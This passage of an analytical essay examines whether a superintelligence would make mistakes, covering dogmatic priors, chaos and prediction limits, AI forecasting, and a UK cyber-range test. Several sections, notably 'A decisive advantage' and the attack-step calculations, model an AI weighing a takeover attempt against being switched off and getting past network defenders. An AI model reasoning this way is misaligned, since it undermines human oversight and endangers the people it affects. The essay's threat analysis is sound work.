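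They constructed a "dogmatic prior", a set of starting beliefs that makes the agent follow almost any given policy because it expects the worst if it deviates. Suppose each of the commuter's days gets a score between 0 and 1, and that route B scores 0.3 on average while route A would score 0.9. The commuter starts out 99% sure that anyone who ever leaves route B will score 0 every day from then on. The expected score from trying A is then at most 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, far below 0.3, so the commuter takes B. Days on route B look the same whether or not the threat is real, so they provide no evidence against it and the 99% never changes. The commuter therefore takes the worse route forever, without making a mistake by the standard of its own beliefs.

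In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI has to predict a sequence of zeros and ones and gets only a third of them right, when random guessing would get half. They also found starting beliefs under which nothing the agent does during a finite lifetime affects the reward it expects. Every way of behaving is then optimal, so the agent cannot make a mistake, but only because nothing would count as one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a third case, in which a version of AIXI with limited computing time takes no actions.

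Leike and Hutter call the programming languages behind their results unnatural, and an engineer would be very unlikely to choose one by accident. But they could not say what makes a language natural, and an earlier attempt at a definition had failed. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) confirms that making the agent explore more is a partial remedy. However, Leike and Hutter point out that one agent with a guarantee of this kind has to explore by trying actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

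This result matters because an agent that "always picks the best action" is guaranteed to perform well only if its starting beliefs are reasonable too, and the phrase omits that condition. The result isn't a reason to expect a real superintelligence to be stupid, since its makers could test it and discard it if it never left route B.

### Errors that nobody can predict

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about superintelligence, uses a weaker standard than perfection. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent efficient, relative to some person and within some domain, if it never makes a real error that the person can systematically predict. The person cannot predict the direction in which the agent's estimates will be wrong, and cannot think of a strategy that would do better than the agent's by the agent's own preferences.

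An efficient agent can be wrong often. Suppose an agent estimates how long each of a hundred journeys will take, and every estimate is off by ten minutes. If about half the estimates are too low and the rest are too high, and nobody can tell in advance which are which, a human critic can't improve them. If they are all too low, anyone who notices can improve them by adding ten minutes.

Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* notes that a strong chess engine does not play perfectly, but people without a computer's help can no longer detect any consistent difference between its moves and the moves that lead to a win. To them, it might as well be a time machine that picks whichever move turns out to win. Arbital adds that the metaphor is a bad guide to how powerful such an agent would be.

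Whether an agent is efficient depends on what the observer knows. The commuter who always takes route A is efficient relative to a neighbour who knows the same percentages, but not relative to one who has heard the traffic report on the radio. Waymo's cars were not efficient at freeway roadworks in 2026, because after the first dozen incidents anybody could predict how they were likely to go wrong next.

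A lack of predictable mistakes is more relevant to a machine's power than a lack of all mistakes. An opponent can prepare for an error only if they can predict it, so a machine with many unpredictable errors may be harder to beat than one with a single predictable weakness. Predictability is also easier to test than perfection, because people can look for patterns in a machine's errors without knowing what a perfect machine would have done.

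But efficiency still requires a standard. We can't say that the agent's strategy is at least as good as any human one without knowing what the agent prefers, and vague preferences make its efficiency vague too. A similar test in *The steering problem*, the Arbital page about running a conference, also needs a standard. The test counts a machine as matching a person at answering questions if the machine's judgements are never predictably worse than the person's, but the page applies it only to tasks where nobody disputes what good performance is.

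### When reasonable judges disagree

Suppose three people judge a machine's choice of conference hall. The first cares most about price, the second about distance from the station, and the third about food. Hall 1 is the cheapest, hall 2 is the closest, and hall 3 has the best food. Hall 4 is worse than hall 1 on all three counts. Whichever hall the machine picks, at least two judges would have picked another. What would it mean, then, to say that the machine made no mistake?

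The claim that the choice is no mistake is most usefully treated as relative to a judge. Choosing hall 1 is no mistake according to the first judge and a mistake according to the second, and there is nothing further to find out. If we called the claim false because somebody reasonable always finds fault with the choice, every possible choice would be a mistake, including the best one, and we could no longer use the word to pick out what to avoid. Calling the claim meaningless because there is no fact about which hall is best goes too far, since all three judges agree that hall 4 is worse than hall 1.

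One way to avoid naming a judge is to count a choice as a mistake only if every judge prefers the same alternative. By this test, hall 4 is a mistake and the other three halls are acceptable. The test resembles Pareto optimality, a standard from economics that can be too weak to rule anything out. Leike and Hutter considered all the worlds a computer could simulate, and called a way of behaving Pareto optimal if no other does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. They proved that every way of behaving meets this standard, because for each one, however foolish, there are worlds that reward it and punish the alternatives.

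Likewise, if one judge likes long walks and bad, expensive food, hall 4 becomes acceptable too. So the test is useful only if somebody first decides which judges are reasonable. In practice people mostly agree about this, so the test can work well enough, but it cannot entirely replace human judgement.

If what counts as a mistake depends on who is judging, a superintelligence cannot be faultless to every judge when judges disagree. It could still be faultless by its own standard or that of whoever controls it. Whose standard it meets matters to the people it affects, though this may not limit what it can do.

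### The careful and competent driver

This problem has come up in British law on driverless cars. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to prepare a statement of safety principles, which must ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for safe driving by people. The phrase is loose enough that the department commissioned research into what the public takes it to mean.

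The UK government published a draft of the principles in June 2026. Its *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* lists five broad themes: controlling the vehicle, noticing and reacting to hazards, following the rules of the road, dealing with other road users, and coping with different conditions. The consultation closed on 9 September. According to BIBA (2026), the trade association of British insurance brokers, the final statement should go before Parliament in 2027 and will guide the transport secretary's decisions about which vehicles to allow. The law therefore leaves the standard loose but gives the transport secretary the job of applying it.

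The standard also allows a range of acceptable driving rather than requiring the best possible driving. One careful and competent driver may wave another car through at a junction and the next may not, and neither has made a mistake. A machine could in principle stay within this range on every journey, so making no mistakes is a meaningful aim, though a much more modest one than perfection. A careful driver may even hit someone who runs out from behind a parked van, which would be a terrible outcome but not a mistake given what the driver knew.

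The British standard of a careful and competent driver requires more than a lower crash rate than the public's. The government's press release, WiredGov's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), says that the cars must do better than the average human driver, but that average includes drunk drivers, who are not careful. Waymo's low crash rates in America would be good evidence under the British standard, but they would not be enough to show that its cars meet it, because a careful and competent driver also doesn't pass a stopped school bus, whether or not a child gets hurt.

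Turing's traffic lights, which show red and green together, are a harder test. One rule requires the driver to stop and another requires the driver to go. If a mistake means breaking a rule, even a perfect driver would make one whatever they did, so the definition is at fault. A careful and competent driver would probably stop, look, and go on slowly once the other traffic had given way, and few people would criticise that.

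Comparing expected losses, as in the left-turn example, gives a similar answer. Stopping to look takes a few seconds and removes most of the risk of a collision, so it has the lower expected loss under any sensible penalties for delay and collision, even though the light is green. Two careful drivers could still disagree about how long to wait.

### A superintelligence that still makes mistakes

*Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for the claim in its title without relying on vague standards. Its author distinguishes knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something, and thinks the second is what we care about when we talk about intelligence. The author argues that theoretical knowledge comes mostly from people trying things and writing down what happened. A superintelligence attempting something radically new would therefore have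 no existing knowledge to help it, and would have to learn by failing. However able it became, it would always face harder problems at the edge of its ability.

One reader objected that human mistakes do not help chimpanzees. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contained an error, but errors at that level hardly affect how people would do in a conflict with chimpanzees. The author agreed and said the post's point was that fallibility makes a superintelligence more dangerous, because it could kill people by accident while attempting some very advanced physics, as well as defeat them on purpose. Its mistakes might make an attack on humanity fail, but the author expected this protection to be small and temporary, because wiping out humans would soon be well within its abilities.

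Another reader asked how much failure an agent could avoid by studying what others had already learned, as people do with schools and books. This reader suspected that existing data contains enough unused practical knowledge to make possible some things nobody has done, with little or no new experiment. An AI might also not need to be right often, because it could think for the equivalent of a thousand years and then try a hundred plans at once, only one of which had to work.

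If an agent tries 100 independent plans, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. So an agent could fail 95% of the time and still almost certainly get what it wants. But plans from a single mind are unlikely to be independent. If they all rest on the same false belief about how people will react, they may all fail together.

A third reader expected mistakes to almost disappear at some extreme level of intelligence, because such an agent would simulate the world instead of fitting rough patterns to data. A simulation can contain millions of identical parts that obey the same few rules, so it needs far less data than a model in which every part has its own adjustable numbers. The agent could use a simulation of atoms to build one of molecules that needs less computation, then one of cells, then one of people. The one exception the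 reader allowed was that no agent could simulate a mind smarter than itself without building it.

This is a good argument about how quickly an agent could learn the rules. It applies less to the current state of the world, which the agent would also have to measure, and in chaotic systems small measurement errors grow quickly. A perfect simulation also wouldn't settle which outcome is best, because the three judges would still disagree even if they knew exactly what would happen at each of the four conference halls.

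### Clear blunders

The obvious objection is that a vague standard can still exclude clear blunders. People may disagree about which hall is best, but nobody would approve of one that had burned down. If a superintelligence never made that kind of blunder, it would be natural to say that it made no mistakes, and pedantic to complain that the standard was vague.

The objection is right about clear cases, as the crash rates of driverless cars illustrate, and it limits the argument from missing standards. A sceptic who wants to show that a superintelligence would often make mistakes needs evidence about its abilities, because a vague standard is not evidence that it would.

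But avoiding clear blunders is a long way from perfection. A conference organiser may have thousands of decisions to make, and reasonable people could disagree about most of them. On those decisions, a superintelligence has no correct answer to find, and if it insisted that its own choice was the only right one, it would be wrong about that at least. (Whether such a machine would trust its conclusions too much is a separate question.)

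Blunders may also become difficult to recognise. In chess, a move that seems to throw away the queen may be the start of a brilliant attack, and the rest of the game will show whether it was. If a superintelligence made a strange decision about how to run a hospital or an economy, people might wait years for the result and then disagree about whether it was good. The LessWrong post expresses doubt that people would be able to recognise a superintelligence's errors at all. This would make supervision difficult, since supervisors could not easily tell a mistake from a good decision they did not understand.

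A loose standard for mistakes would not make the machine any weaker. People often make clear blunders, including ones they could have avoided with what they knew at the time. An agent that avoided only those blunders would have a large advantage over people without being perfect by anyone's standard.

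## How far limits on prediction restrict power

An agent that never made a clear blunder would still meet events it could not foresee. In the 2023 post *superintelligence is not omniscience*, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson argue that in many systems, approximate knowledge of the present does not give even approximate knowledge of the distant future. Many people picture a superintelligence as something like the intelligence that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814, which would know every force in nature and the position of every object, and would calculate the entire future from them. Heninger and Johnson argue that nothing in our universe could do this.

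### The prediction horizon

Such systems are chaotic, which means that small errors grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster measures the current state of a system with a small error δ, and errors grow at a rate λ. After a time *t*, the error in the forecast is:

δ × *e*^(λ*t*)

Let Δ be the error at which the forecast becomes no better than the system's long-run average. The prediction horizon *T* is the time the error takes to grow from δ to Δ, so δ × *e*^(λ*T*) = Δ. Dividing by δ and taking logarithms gives:

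*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

A forecast's useful range grows only logarithmically with the precision of the initial measurements, so better measurement extends it little. Suppose errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, which makes their growth rate λ about 0.35 per day, and the forecast is useless once it is wrong by 6.4 degrees.

| Error in today's measurements | Doublings until the forecast is useless | Prediction horizon |
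|---|---|---|
| 0.1 degrees | 6 | 12 days |
| 0.0001 degrees | 16 | 32 days |
| 0.0000001 degrees | 26 | 52 days |

Each thousandfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by about 20 days. To forecast the temperature a year ahead, one would have to measure today's to within about 10⁻⁵⁴ degrees, far more precisely than air temperature can be defined.

A more intelligent agent could reduce some errors in prediction by building better thermometers and writing better equations. But Heninger and Johnson list several sources of error, and no agent can remove all of them. Instruments have finite precision, computers round their numbers, and something outside the system always disturbs it a little. Even without these errors, quantum physics would leave some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, which chaos can amplify until it affects things people can see.

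How much chaos limits prediction depends mostly on λ, the rate at which small errors grow. The solar system is chaotic, but an error in the positions of the inner planets takes roughly five million years to grow by a factor of *e*, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. Chaos interferes with a plan only if the plan requires forecasts beyond the prediction horizon.

### Is the weather worse than the formula?

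According to the formula, a forecaster with good enough instruments could predict as far ahead as they liked. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz, a founder of chaos theory, thought this might not be true of the weather. In *The Predictability of a Flow Which Possesses Many Scales of Motion* (1969), he considered a fluid with eddies of many sizes, where small eddies change faster than large ones. An error about a gust of wind soon becomes an error about a thunderstorm, and later about a whole weather system.

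Suppose an error about patterns half the size of the largest ones takes 5 days to spoil the forecast of the largest. In the kind of turbulence Lorenz assumed, halving the size of an eddy multiplies its lifetime by about 0.63. An error one size further down therefore takes about 3.1 days to spread up to the half-sized patterns, the next takes 2 days, and so on:

5 + 3.1 + 2.0 + 1.3 + … ≈ 13.5 days

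Better instruments confine the first error to smaller eddies, which adds another term to the sum, but the terms shrink so quickly that the total never passes 13.5 days. A forecaster who tracked three sizes of eddy could predict about 10 days ahead, and one who tracked ten sizes could predict 13.4 days ahead. Tracking even smaller eddies would then add almost nothing. Lorenz himself estimated limits of about an hour for individual clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

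The result depends on how fast the lifetimes shrink. If every step took 5 days regardless of size, each new term would add another 5 days and the horizon would have no limit. So Lorenz gave a reason to think the horizon might be finite, but he did not prove it.

AI weather models have recently reopened the question of whether anyone can forecast the weather beyond the traditional horizon of about two weeks. These models learn from decades of past weather instead of calculating the physics step by step. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price et al., 2025) compared Google DeepMind's GenCast with the leading conventional system on 1,320 measures, at up to 15 days ahead, and found that GenCast was more accurate on 97% of them. That is a large improvement within the two-week horizon, but it doesn't show whether forecasting beyond it is possible.

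In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025), Vonich and Hakim studied how far ahead the weather can be predicted. They adjusted the starting conditions given to GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, until its forecast came as close as possible to what happened. They did this for two forecasts a day throughout 2020. The adjustments cut the average error at 10 days by 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days.

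Nobody could have issued those forecasts at the time, because Vonich and Hakim needed data on the later weather to find the right starting point. The adjustments may also have suited the peculiarities of GraphCast as much as the real atmosphere. When Vonich and Hakim ran a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, from the same starting points, its errors fell by 21% at most. Selz and Craig had earlier found, in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023), that very small errors grow much too slowly in Pangu-Weather. A model with this fault will make the weather look more predictable than it is.

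The two-week limit is therefore less certain than it used to be. Heninger and Johnson wrote that weather simulations become useless after about 10 days, which now looks a little pessimistic. But their conclusion requires only that prediction have some limit, and forecasting the weather a month ahead would still fall far short of predicting the entire future, as Laplace imagined.

### From unpredictable systems to limited agents

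Heninger and Johnson conclude that chaotic systems offer diminishing returns to intelligence, because an agent that can't predict much better can't plan much better either. They don't claim that intelligence becomes useless. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next March, but anyone can look up how often it rains there in March, and an insurance company can make money using such statistics. This approach fails for some chaotic systems, because their averages also change unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

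People may also be unpredictable, because single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that this makes some important human behaviour impossible to foresee, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to control anyone precisely over the long term. One commenter on *superintelligence is not omniscience* replied that humans are easy to manipulate and that many other humans already do it. A fraudster, for example, needs to know only that enough victims will pay, not what each one will say. Another commenter found the idea mildly reassuring, because if chaos in the mind meant that a manipulator had to keep intervening, a victim could escape its influence by going on a nature retreat.

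Lawrence, the machine-learning researcher who compared intelligence with machining, argues that the world is too complicated to simulate exactly. Every agent therefore has to reason with simplified models, and nobody knows exactly how the world will differ from them. Reducing this error takes exponentially more computation. Beyond some point in the future, the errors are too large for the forecast to be useful, and faster computers stop helping. He therefore expects the growth of intelligence to level off. He compares believers in unlimited intelligence with the inventors who tried to build perpetual motion machines before physicists understood the limits on engines.

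Heat engines are a good comparison for limits on prediction, but they also show how little a limit may matter in practice. When Sadi Carnot worked out the maximum efficiency of a heat engine in 1824, the best steam engines turned a few per cent of their heat into work. The best modern power stations turn more than half of it into work, a more than tenfold improvement that is still within Carnot's limit.

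Heylighen relies less on chaos than on the number of possibilities. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are around 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the observable universe. The problem is harder in the real world, which has no fixed list of moves. He imagines an AI whose goal is to make paperclips and that decides to eliminate every obstacle first. Its list would have to include hurricanes, rust, termites, power cuts, meteorites, software bugs and nesting birds, and it would never end. The solutions also interfere with one another. If the AI replaces wood with metal to keep out termites, it has to deal with rust, and if it replaces metal with concrete, the concrete may rot. He concludes that no agent, however intelligent, could eliminate all possible obstacles.

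Heylighen's calculation rules out an agent that plans for everything, but a powerful agent could instead prepare for the most likely problems and fix the rest as they arise. People have built railways this way, without a complete list of what could go wrong, and chess programs beat every human without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences. Heylighen himself explains that language models avoid the combinatorial explosion by learning which few next steps are worth considering.

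### How much room forecasting has

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that humans are already close to the limit on most practical tasks, and that chess, where machines far outclass people, is an exception. To make this view testable, they predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

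The first prediction has held so far. The best bots and a team of professional forecasters tied in the summer of 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute considers its own results more consistent with parity than with a machine lead. But machines would also have to reach parity before they could pull far ahead. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls forecasting a great test case. He writes that if AI stays near the level of the best humans, Kapoor and Narayanan may be right about other skills too, and that if it keeps improving, people should worry that the same will happen with those skills. He expects to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

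In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander then tried to estimate how much forecasting could still improve. He imagined a prediction market that gives a 50% chance to an event that later happens, and made three rough estimates of the probability the best possible AI would have given. He based them on how much prediction markets once improved on simple statistics, how much an elite forecasting team improved on ordinary professionals, and how far chess programs have moved ahead of chess champions. The estimates were 54%, 56% and 62%.

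An average of 54% instead of 50% can reflect a much larger gain in how often the AI is right. Suppose the AI looks at many questions that the market puts at 50%, and each time it gives one outcome 64% and the other 36%. If it is well calibrated, the outcome it favours happens 64% of the time, so it calls nearly two out of three questions correctly, whereas guessing from the market's odds would be no better than tossing a coin. Yet the average probability it gives to whatever happens is only 0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36, or about 54%. By the same calculation, an average of 62% would mean calling about three out of four correctly.

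Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the study of prediction markets behind the first estimate, expects less. The study found that markets for American football, baseball and film revenues beat very simple statistical models by only 3% to 6%. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he suggests that most things people want to predict are about as hard to predict as next month's weather. Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that sport is a special case, since leagues use salary caps and draft systems to keep teams evenly matched. On one standard scale of accuracy, sports markets beat a flat guess of 50% by 0.04 points, while professional forecasters beat it by 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions. Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters.

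Reeves also denies that forecasting is a test case for anything else. He compares it to Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. Failing to beat people at Candy Land would not show that a machine was weak. Reeves expects AI to become vastly better than people at most things, "just not forecasting in particular". I think this disagreement matters more for the sceptical argument, because an agent could be no better than people at predicting elections and far better at designing weapons.

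Tournaments may also understate how much room there is to improve on human forecasts. Kapoor and Narayanan describe two imaginary forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead. They use this to argue that nobody can check estimates of the risk of human extinction. But it also means that a machine far better than people at judging very rare events, such as those that start wars and epidemics, could score no better than people in a tournament.

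People also can't easily tell an absolute limit from a human one. The LessWrong post *ai is not normal technology* gives the example of predicting protein shapes, where accuracy was stuck at around 40% until DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. Before AlphaFold, someone could have mistaken 40% for the absolute limit. The post is less convincing on persuasion. It cites a controlled study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than humans in one-to-one debates. Changing someone's opinion in a debate is much easier than getting them to act against their own interests, so Kapoor and Narayanan's second prediction remains mostly untested.

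### Control without prediction

A commenter on *superintelligence is not omniscience* objected that intelligence is about making things happen, and that predicting them is only one way to do so. People responded to the weather both by forecasting it and by building roofs. An expert pinball player can't predict where the ball will be in a minute, but keeps it in the parts of the table where the flippers can still reach it. Another commenter suggested asking an intelligent adviser for plans that don't depend on unpredictable facts.

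An agent that can observe and correct errors faster than they grow can control a system without predicting it far ahead. For example, a broom balanced on someone's palm is unstable, though not chaotic, and a small tilt doubles about every fifth of a second. Over a minute, an uncorrected error would double about 300 times, so predicting the broom's position a minute ahead is hopeless. Yet with practice people can keep a broom upright for a minute, because they keep watching it and adjusting their hand, and so never need to predict more than a fraction of a second ahead.

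Chaos can even help an agent that wants to change something. If small differences grow quickly, a small push in the right place can have a large effect. NASA's engineers used this in the 1980s to send ISEE-3, an old spacecraft with little fuel left, to meet a comet. The combined gravity of the Earth, Moon and Sun makes some paths so sensitive that a slight change of speed at the right moment sent the spacecraft somewhere completely different.

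But a small push is useful only if the agent knows where it will lead. As one commenter put it, an agent cannot control a system beyond its ability to predict it. NASA could predict where a small push would send the spacecraft because it could measure the path precisely and space is nearly empty. Someone who wanted to steer a storm by waving a fan would need to know about every other gust that might grow just as fast, including those from passing lorries. They would also have to keep making corrections, since a chaotic system soon leaves the course set by an earlier push.

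It is harder still when someone resists. In the same discussion, one reader pointed out that an opponent who observes and reacts quickly can cancel out a clever intervention without being nearly as clever. The opponent can also act at random, for example by tossing a coin to choose a convoy's road, and intelligence cannot predict a fair coin toss. A few simple precautions can therefore remove much of a superior agent's advantage in prediction. These precautions are less useful if the superior agent has more convoys and can block both roads.

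### Winning most of the time

No agent can foresee everything, so any real superintelligence would sometimes lose contests. How much this reduces its power depends on how the contests are arranged.

If an agent has a 60% chance of winning each contest with its rivals, and the contests are independent, its chance of winning most of them rises quickly with the number of contests.

| Number of contests | Chance of winning the majority |
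|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 101 | 98% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.99% |

A casino is confident of making money over a year even though it loses almost half of the even-money bets at its roulette tables. On a wheel with a single zero, it wins these bets 19 times out of 37, or about 51% of the time. An agent that traded in markets, competed for customers or ran thousands of small research projects would be in a similar position, and its individual failures would hardly matter.

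A single decisive contest gives no such safety, because an agent with a 60% chance of winning also has a 40% chance of losing everything. If it has to win five such contests in a row, its chance of success falls to 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

Contests may not be independent either, for the same reason that plans from a single mind may not be. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent has badly misunderstood how people will respond to it. If so, it wins only 30% of its contests, and otherwise it wins 67.5%. Its overall rate is still 60% (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 67.5%). But its chance of winning most of 101 contests is now only about 80%, and adding more contests doesn't raise it, because the agent will almost certainly lose the majority if it has misunderstood people.

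Long plans have a similar weakness. If a plan has 100 steps, each step works 99% of the time, and any failure ruins the plan, its chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Sceptics can reasonably point to this when someone describes how a superintelligence would take over the world in a long series of moves.

People complete plans with far more than 100 steps, even though they are less than 99% reliable at each step, because they notice most failures and repair them. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs nine errors in ten, only 0.1% of steps fail for good, and a 100-step plan succeeds with a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. Repairing 99 errors in 100 raises this to 99%. The ability to recover can therefore matter more than the ability to avoid errors. Without repairs, the agent would have to make a tenth as many errors to reach 90%.

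An agent can repair an error only if it notices the error, has time to fix it, and the error is reversible. Errors are easy to notice when a program crashes, but hard to notice when a rival government has quietly become suspicious. A plan that depends on secrecy may also include steps that can't be retried after they fail.

### A decisive advantage

These calculations are relevant to Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. This is much less than absolute power. An agent could have such an advantage without being able to predict the weather three weeks ahead, cure every disease or win every battle, as long as nobody else could stop it from getting its way in the end.

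Bostrom recognises that a group with such an advantage may not use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not try to conquer the world. He thinks human groups may hold back because of what they might lose, because they can't coordinate, or because they aren't sure that their advantage is decisive. He doubts that these reasons would restrain an AI as strongly.

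Uncertainty should deter some AIs from trying to seize control. Suppose an attempt has a 60% chance of success and the AI's makers will switch it off if it fails. If the AI values full control at 100 points and being switched off at zero, the attempt is worth 60 points on average. An AI that values its present situation at 70 points would do better not to try, but one that values it at 20 would do better to try, unless waiting would improve its chances. The deterrent effect therefore depends on what the AI already has and what it expects to happen to it. Uncertainty also offers little protection from an AI that can gain power gradually.

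In *Ethical Guidelines for a Superintelligence*, his 2015 review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned the link between intelligence and power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their enormous power over other animals. Davis replied that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. Elephants, for example, have vastly bigger brains than mice but do not rule over them. He suggested that people may have little to fear from a superintelligence if its advantage over them is like an elephant's over a mouse.

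Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered Davis in *Davis on AI Capability and Motivation* (2015). He thought Davis had attributed stronger claims to Bostrom than Bostrom had made, including that an AI would be virtually omnipotent. Bensinger pointed out that humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees even though human power is limited in many ways. An AI would not need to be all-powerful to have such an advantage over humans.

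Bensinger's reply refutes the view that people are safe as long as an AI can't be omnipotent. It doesn't refute Davis's better point, that greater intelligence won't always bring greater power. Chimpanzees have no say in what humans invent, whereas people can inspect an AI, limit its access and switch it off while it is still weak. The elephant is a poor example too, since nobody claims that elephants are better than mice at engineering or strategy. Whether greater intelligence gives an AI more power depends on whether its advantage lies in abilities that produce power, and whether it can use them before anyone responds.

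### What slows intelligence down

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, listed several limits on intelligence in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay that is otherwise very optimistic about what powerful AI could do. The first is the speed of the outside world. Cells take time to divide, and experiments on mice can go only as fast as the animals' biology allows. The second is a lack of data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and a cleverer physicist would have the same problem. The third is chaos, because even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can now. The last two are the laws of physics and human constraints, such as legislation and the need for volunteers in medical trials.

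The first limit can have a large effect on its own. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with six years of thinking and four years of waiting for experiments and trials. An AI that thinks 100 times faster would cut the six years to about three weeks, but the project would still take a little over four years. Even infinitely fast thought would make the project only 2.5 times faster. To do better, the AI would have to shorten the waiting, by running trials in parallel or finding a faster test.

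Amodei expects intelligence to get around many of these limits eventually. For instance, a new laboratory method might replace an experiment on live animals. He predicts that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, about a tenfold increase in speed. That would change the world enormously, but not instantly. As the head of an AI company, he has an interest in promising great benefits, but less obvious reason to exaggerate what might delay them.

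His list is more useful than the horizon formula for judging power, because it separates limits that stop an agent from limits that only delay it. No agent will ever send a signal faster than light, but a missing measurement may be available next year to anyone who builds the instrument. Delay could matter a great deal in a conflict, because it gives other people time to notice and respond. But rivals have to wait for the same experiments, and an AI might break some of the constraints, such as laws against testing drugs without consent.

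Limits on prediction also restrict power less where a machine can try things and learn the results quickly. Breaking into a computer doesn't require waiting for cells to grow, as many biology experiments do. An attempt can run in minutes, and the intruder soon learns whether it worked. If fallible machines can gain power anywhere, computer networks are a likely place for them to do so first.

### A network without defenders

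On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. Zero Energy imitated a company's network, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's two models broke in without help in every run that finished, and both did original security research in the process. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded, and no model had beaten the institute's smaller, weakly defended test network until April.

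The test favoured the attackers in several ways. The models ran without their safeguards, and a setup mistake gave them extra access at the start. Most importantly, nobody was defending the network.

Defenders can make long plans much less likely to succeed. Without them, an attacker loses a few minutes and a little money when a step fails. It can then try something else, so it may eventually succeed even if most of its ideas are bad. Suppose instead that the attack takes 100 steps, and defenders have a 1% chance of noticing each one and shutting the attacker out for good. The chance of getting through falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, even if the attacker is just as skilled. With a 5% chance of being noticed at each step, it falls to about 0.6%.

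A low price per attempt can make up for a low chance of success. At $168 an attempt, $100,000 would pay for nearly 600 attempts. If each had an independent 0.6% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 97% of the time. Repeated attempts on one company would not be independent, since the defenders would learn from the first few and close the gaps, but an attacker could instead try 600 different companies and expect to get into three or four.

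## Whether a superintelligence would act rigidly

The popular picture of an unbending superintelligence combines three kinds of rigidity that can exist separately. An agent is rigid in its goals if nothing it learns or hears changes what it is trying to achieve, rigid in its methods if it keeps using them when they are failing, and rigid in its confidence if contrary evidence doesn't make it less sure of its conclusions. An attacker that tries company after company until it breaks into one is flexible in its methods, even if nothing could persuade it to stop trying.

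A chess program is rigid only in its goal. It always tries to win, even against an upset child. But it may spend ten moves preparing an attack and drop it at once when its opponent leaves a rook undefended on the other side of the board. It also revises its estimate of who is winning, sometimes drastically, as it looks further ahead.

| | Goal | Methods | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-park barrier | Fixed | Fixed | Has no beliefs to revise |
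| Chess program | Fixed | Flexible | Flexible |
| Clerk who applies one procedure to every new policy | Flexible | Fixed | Could be either |
| Pundit who changes sides but is always certain | Flexible | Flexible | Fixed |

Rigid methods and rigid confidence are handicaps for an agent. A superintelligence outperforms people in nearly every cognitive domain, presumably including changing plans and judging how far to trust a conclusion, so it should have little of this rigidity. An idealised agent with unlucky starting beliefs can stay dogmatic forever, but its makers would probably notice. Intelligence gives an agent no obvious reason to be flexible about its goals, however, because a fixed goal isn't a handicap in the same way. A chess program, for example, would not play better if its goal were sometimes to lose.

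### When it pays to wait

Lawrence complains that Bostrom makes hardly any use of uncertainty when he imagines future machines, which gives the impression that a superintelligence would act with unnerving confidence. Lawrence would expect it to hesitate. The ancient Greek sceptic Aenesidemus recommended suspending judgement in the face of uncertainty, which Lawrence takes to mean holding off from action. He points out that the mathematics of controlling systems subject to chance leads to the same advice. The wait is limited, because doubt shrinks as information comes in and a deadline eventually forces a decision. How long to wait depends on the deadline, the drawbacks of acting and the consequences of being wrong.

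Suppose a plan has a 60% chance of being good, in which case it gains 10 points, and a 40% chance of being bad, in which case it loses 20. Acting now gives an average of:

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

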